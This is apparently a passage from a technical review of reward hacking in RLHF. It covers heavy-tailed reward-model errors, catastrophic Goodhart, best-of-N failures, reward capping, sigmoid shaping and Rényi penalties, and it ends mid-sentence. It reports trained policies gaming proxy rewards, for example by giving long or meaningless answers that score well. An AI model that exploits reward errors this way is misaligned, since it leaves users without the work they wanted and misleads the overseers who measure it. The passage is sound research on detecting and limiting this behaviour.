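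A loss of variety during training can become permanent, because a policy learns only from the answers it generates. If clipping helps reduce the probability of a correct but unusual solution to one in a million, about one in 62,500 groups of 16 answers will contain it. Removing the clipping limits at that point would do little to bring the solution back. To find out how often this happens, researchers could train one model with the upper limit and one without it, then continue training both with the same settings and see whether the difference in variety disappears.

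## Does truncation help when the reward model is wrong in its tail?

Truncating rewards limits how much a policy can gain from a few outputs with extremely high scores. It does not correct errors below the cap, and a policy can learn to exploit those too. Robust estimation theory does not cover this case, because it treats extreme values as random draws that the learner cannot influence. A reward model that overrates an output does so every time it scores that output, so training can make the output more common.

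In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score U is a proxy reward, the sum of an answer's true value V and an error X:

U = V + X

Training maximises the average of U minus a KL penalty, which is a coefficient β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the base model π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π

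Developers add the penalty to keep the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is reliable.

### Extreme rewards at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Every power law meets this definition, including those with finite variance.

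Their construction picks a high score t and raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then add at least t · c/t = c to the average reward, apart from a small correction that vanishes as t grows. If the base model gives them a total probability of p(t), the KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log((c/t) / p(t))

For a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls to zero as t rises. The gain stays at or above c, however large we choose c to be.

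The table shows this for c = 10. In the power-law case, the base model's scores exceed u with probability u⁻³, and the average reward rises by 15. In the exponential case, the probability is e⁻ᵘ, and the average rises by 10.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

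With the power law, the new policy answers like the base model at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average V. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy becomes no more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

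The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. At the lowest threshold in the table, the base model produces one extreme answer per billion. A run that samples ten million answers would have about a 1% chance of including one, unless milder errors led the policy towards such answers.

### Light-tailed errors

When the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. In the exponential case above, each one-point increase in average reward requires about one unit of KL, however high the threshold.

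Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

If the error X is independent of the true value V, the factor e^(X/β) does not change which values of V the policy favours. For Gaussian V with variance σ², the average true value rises by σ²/β, so weakening the penalty β always increases it. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite, so no best policy exists.

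Independence is a strong assumption. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection without it. In best-of-N selection, a program samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. They assume the true reward is bounded. As N grows, the average true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are independent and Gaussian, and falls back to the base model's average if they are heavy-tailed. With exponential tails, it levels off between those two values.

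If the errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on the true reward, selection with a large N favours answers at the quality level where scores vary most. If these answers are bad, selection does worse than choosing at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for problems with right and wrong answers. If correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

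N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this is about 260. All the tails in this example are Gaussian, so light tails alone do not make a reward model safe to optimise.

### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama answers were close to Gaussian, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

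Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The Llama model gave the highest-scoring sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could always choose from the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the base model's answers and gain far more.

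They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails. However, the search could not cover all possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

It is also hard to distinguish light tails from mildly heavy ones by sampling, which matters because the catastrophic Goodhart theorem applies to a power-law tail but not to an exponential one. The top 1% of 16,000 answers contains 160 scores. For a sample of that size, a standard formula given in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) implies a standard error of about 0.08 for a tail-shape parameter that is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/α for a power law. A power law with α = 10 has a shape of 0.1, so 160 scores are barely enough to distinguish it from an exponential tail.

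In newer work, Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, the pattern that makes best-of-N fail at large N.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a Python programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. With Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues had found no clear heavy tail in a Starling-7B model, so reward models can fail badly within an ordinary range of scores.

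### What a cap on the reward guarantees

The construction with rare extreme outputs no longer works if we cap the reward. If we limit the power-law scores above to between 0 and 10, moving 1% of the probability onto outputs whose uncapped scores exceed 1,000 raises the average reward by less than 0.1, compared with 15 without the cap.

For any reward between 0 and M, Pinsker's inequality gives a general limit:

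gain in average reward ≤ M · √(KL/2)

The square root limits how much probability can have moved. With M = 10 and KL = 0.02, the gain is at most 1. If the true value also lies between 0 and 10, it can fall by at most 1.

At KL = 2 the limit equals M, so the inequality no longer restricts anything. Even modest optimisation can reach this value. If there are no ties, best-of-N selection has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which first exceeds 2 at N = 20.

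In the power-law example, a KL divergence of 2.8 is enough for half of a policy's outputs to score at the cap, which raises the average capped reward from 1.5 to 5.7. The cap removes any reason to prefer a score of 1,000 to one of 10. But if the scores near 10 are also errors, the policy still learns to produce the outputs that receive them.

The cap also has to apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a bounded function only to the average reward does not work, because a policy can reach a high average with a few extreme outputs. It then does best by staying close to the base model in the rest of its outputs.

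A cap can do harm when extreme rewards are real, as in the earlier two-action example. Kwa and colleagues point to stock trading, where an agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Squashing the scores into a bounded range doesn't change which response best-of-N selects if it preserves their order, because best-of-N picks the highest score. Limiting N can help. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, then tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, accuracy was on average 9.2 percentage points higher with the chosen limit than with N = 32.

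### Bounded rewards in training

In training, the size of each reward matters as well as its rank, because it affects the size of the update. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of bounding rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that agreed with held-out preferences about 70% of the time.

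Their own method replaces the score r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. Near r = r_ref, an extra point of score raises the reward by about 0.25. At five points above r_ref, another point adds less than 0.01.

The table gives win rates against the starting model, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers.

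| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference answer | 70.8% |

The unshaped run showed severe reward hacking, with the proxy reward rising while the policy produced long, sometimes meaningless answers. In a related experiment, a policy trained with unshaped rewards was asked to compare the prices of two holidays. It described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

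Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean of the policy's scores, so the maximum reward rose as the scores did. Fixed ceilings worked better in the same setting, where lowering the ceiling reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the win rate fell with the rescaled reward but stayed high with the sigmoid. They also found that the reward model's preference probability tracked the judged win rate only up to about 0.8. A probability of 0.8 means a score just 1.4 points above the reference answer, so the reward model became unreliable well before its extreme scores. The sigmoid still rewards the policy for entering this unreliable region, but by at most 0.2.

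Results on other models were mixed. With PPO, training with the unshaped reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but both remained stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. The table shows final win rates with GRPO, this time judged by GPT-5-nano.

| Model | Unshaped | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.81 |

On Llama, the win rate still fell while the proxy reward rose, so the sigmoid reduced reward hacking without preventing it. It also had little effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was keeping performance near its peak for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a good point.

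Part of this benefit may come from stabilising the critic, PPO's network for predicting future rewards, and have little to do with errors in the reward model. Very large rewards destabilise the critic. The sigmoid helped less in GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that critic stability is an important source of the improvement. If so, bounding the reward helps partly because it limits variance.

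### Rényi regularisation

Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order q, for q above 1:

D_q(π‖π₀) = 1/(q − 1) · log E[(π(y)/π₀(y))^q]

The average is over answers from the base model. As q approaches 1, D_q becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders penalise large probability ratios more heavily, even on very rare outputs.

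In the power-law example, moving probability above thresholds of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million gave ever smaller KL divergences, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 rose from 11.5 to 16.1 and then 20.7. A penalty based on this Rényi divergence therefore grows as probability moves to rarer and more extreme outputs.

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a limit on D_q. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to

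(r − s)^(1/(q − 1)) if r > s, and 0 otherwise

where the threshold s depends on the limit. Their method thus truncates the weights and not the reward. The zero weights fall on low-scoring answers, so what restrains the extreme ones is the power law. For q = 2 and s = 0, an answer scoring 100 gets 100 times the weight of an answer scoring 1. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get about 10⁴³ times the weight.

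Their main theorem covers rewards with tails of the form exp(−(u/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and θ below 1 means a heavy tail. The gain in average proxy reward is at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_q + A)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the scale of the reward and A depends on q and θ. The gain is therefore finite for any finite D_q, which is not true of KL. But the bound remains above 2C even when D_q is zero, so it does not show that a small divergence means a small gain. It also leaves out power laws.

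For q = 2, a short argument covers power laws with finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward with standard deviation σ under the base model can gain at most

σ · √(e^(D₂) − 1)

In the power-law example, σ is 0.87, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the gain to 0.12. With a tail index of 1.5, a similar argument requires a divergence of order above 3.

All these bounds concern the proxy reward, so a policy that satisfies them may still gain its reward from the reward model's errors, as it may under a cap.

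Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Ordinary reward models appear light-tailed, so the researchers made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256. They measured success with a stronger reward model not used in training.

With a KL penalty and these heavier tails, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, that score typically rose and then levelled off. The pattern was similar with heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards, and when a policy searched for token sequences that exploited a reward model.

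The comparison used the same penalty coefficient for every order q. Since D_q never decreases as q rises, a higher order also means a stronger penalty, so some of the improvement may come simply from keeping the policy closer to the base model. The training score and the measure of success both came from reward models, which may share errors that a person would notice.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) select among sampled answers using weights adjusted to each prompt. They estimate the tail from the scores, then use nearly exponential weights if it is light and nearly linear weights, as with q = 2, if it is heavy. This outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. But they scale scores to between 0 and 1, so a "heavy tail" here means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few have enormous scores, which is the case that makes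 a KL penalty fail.
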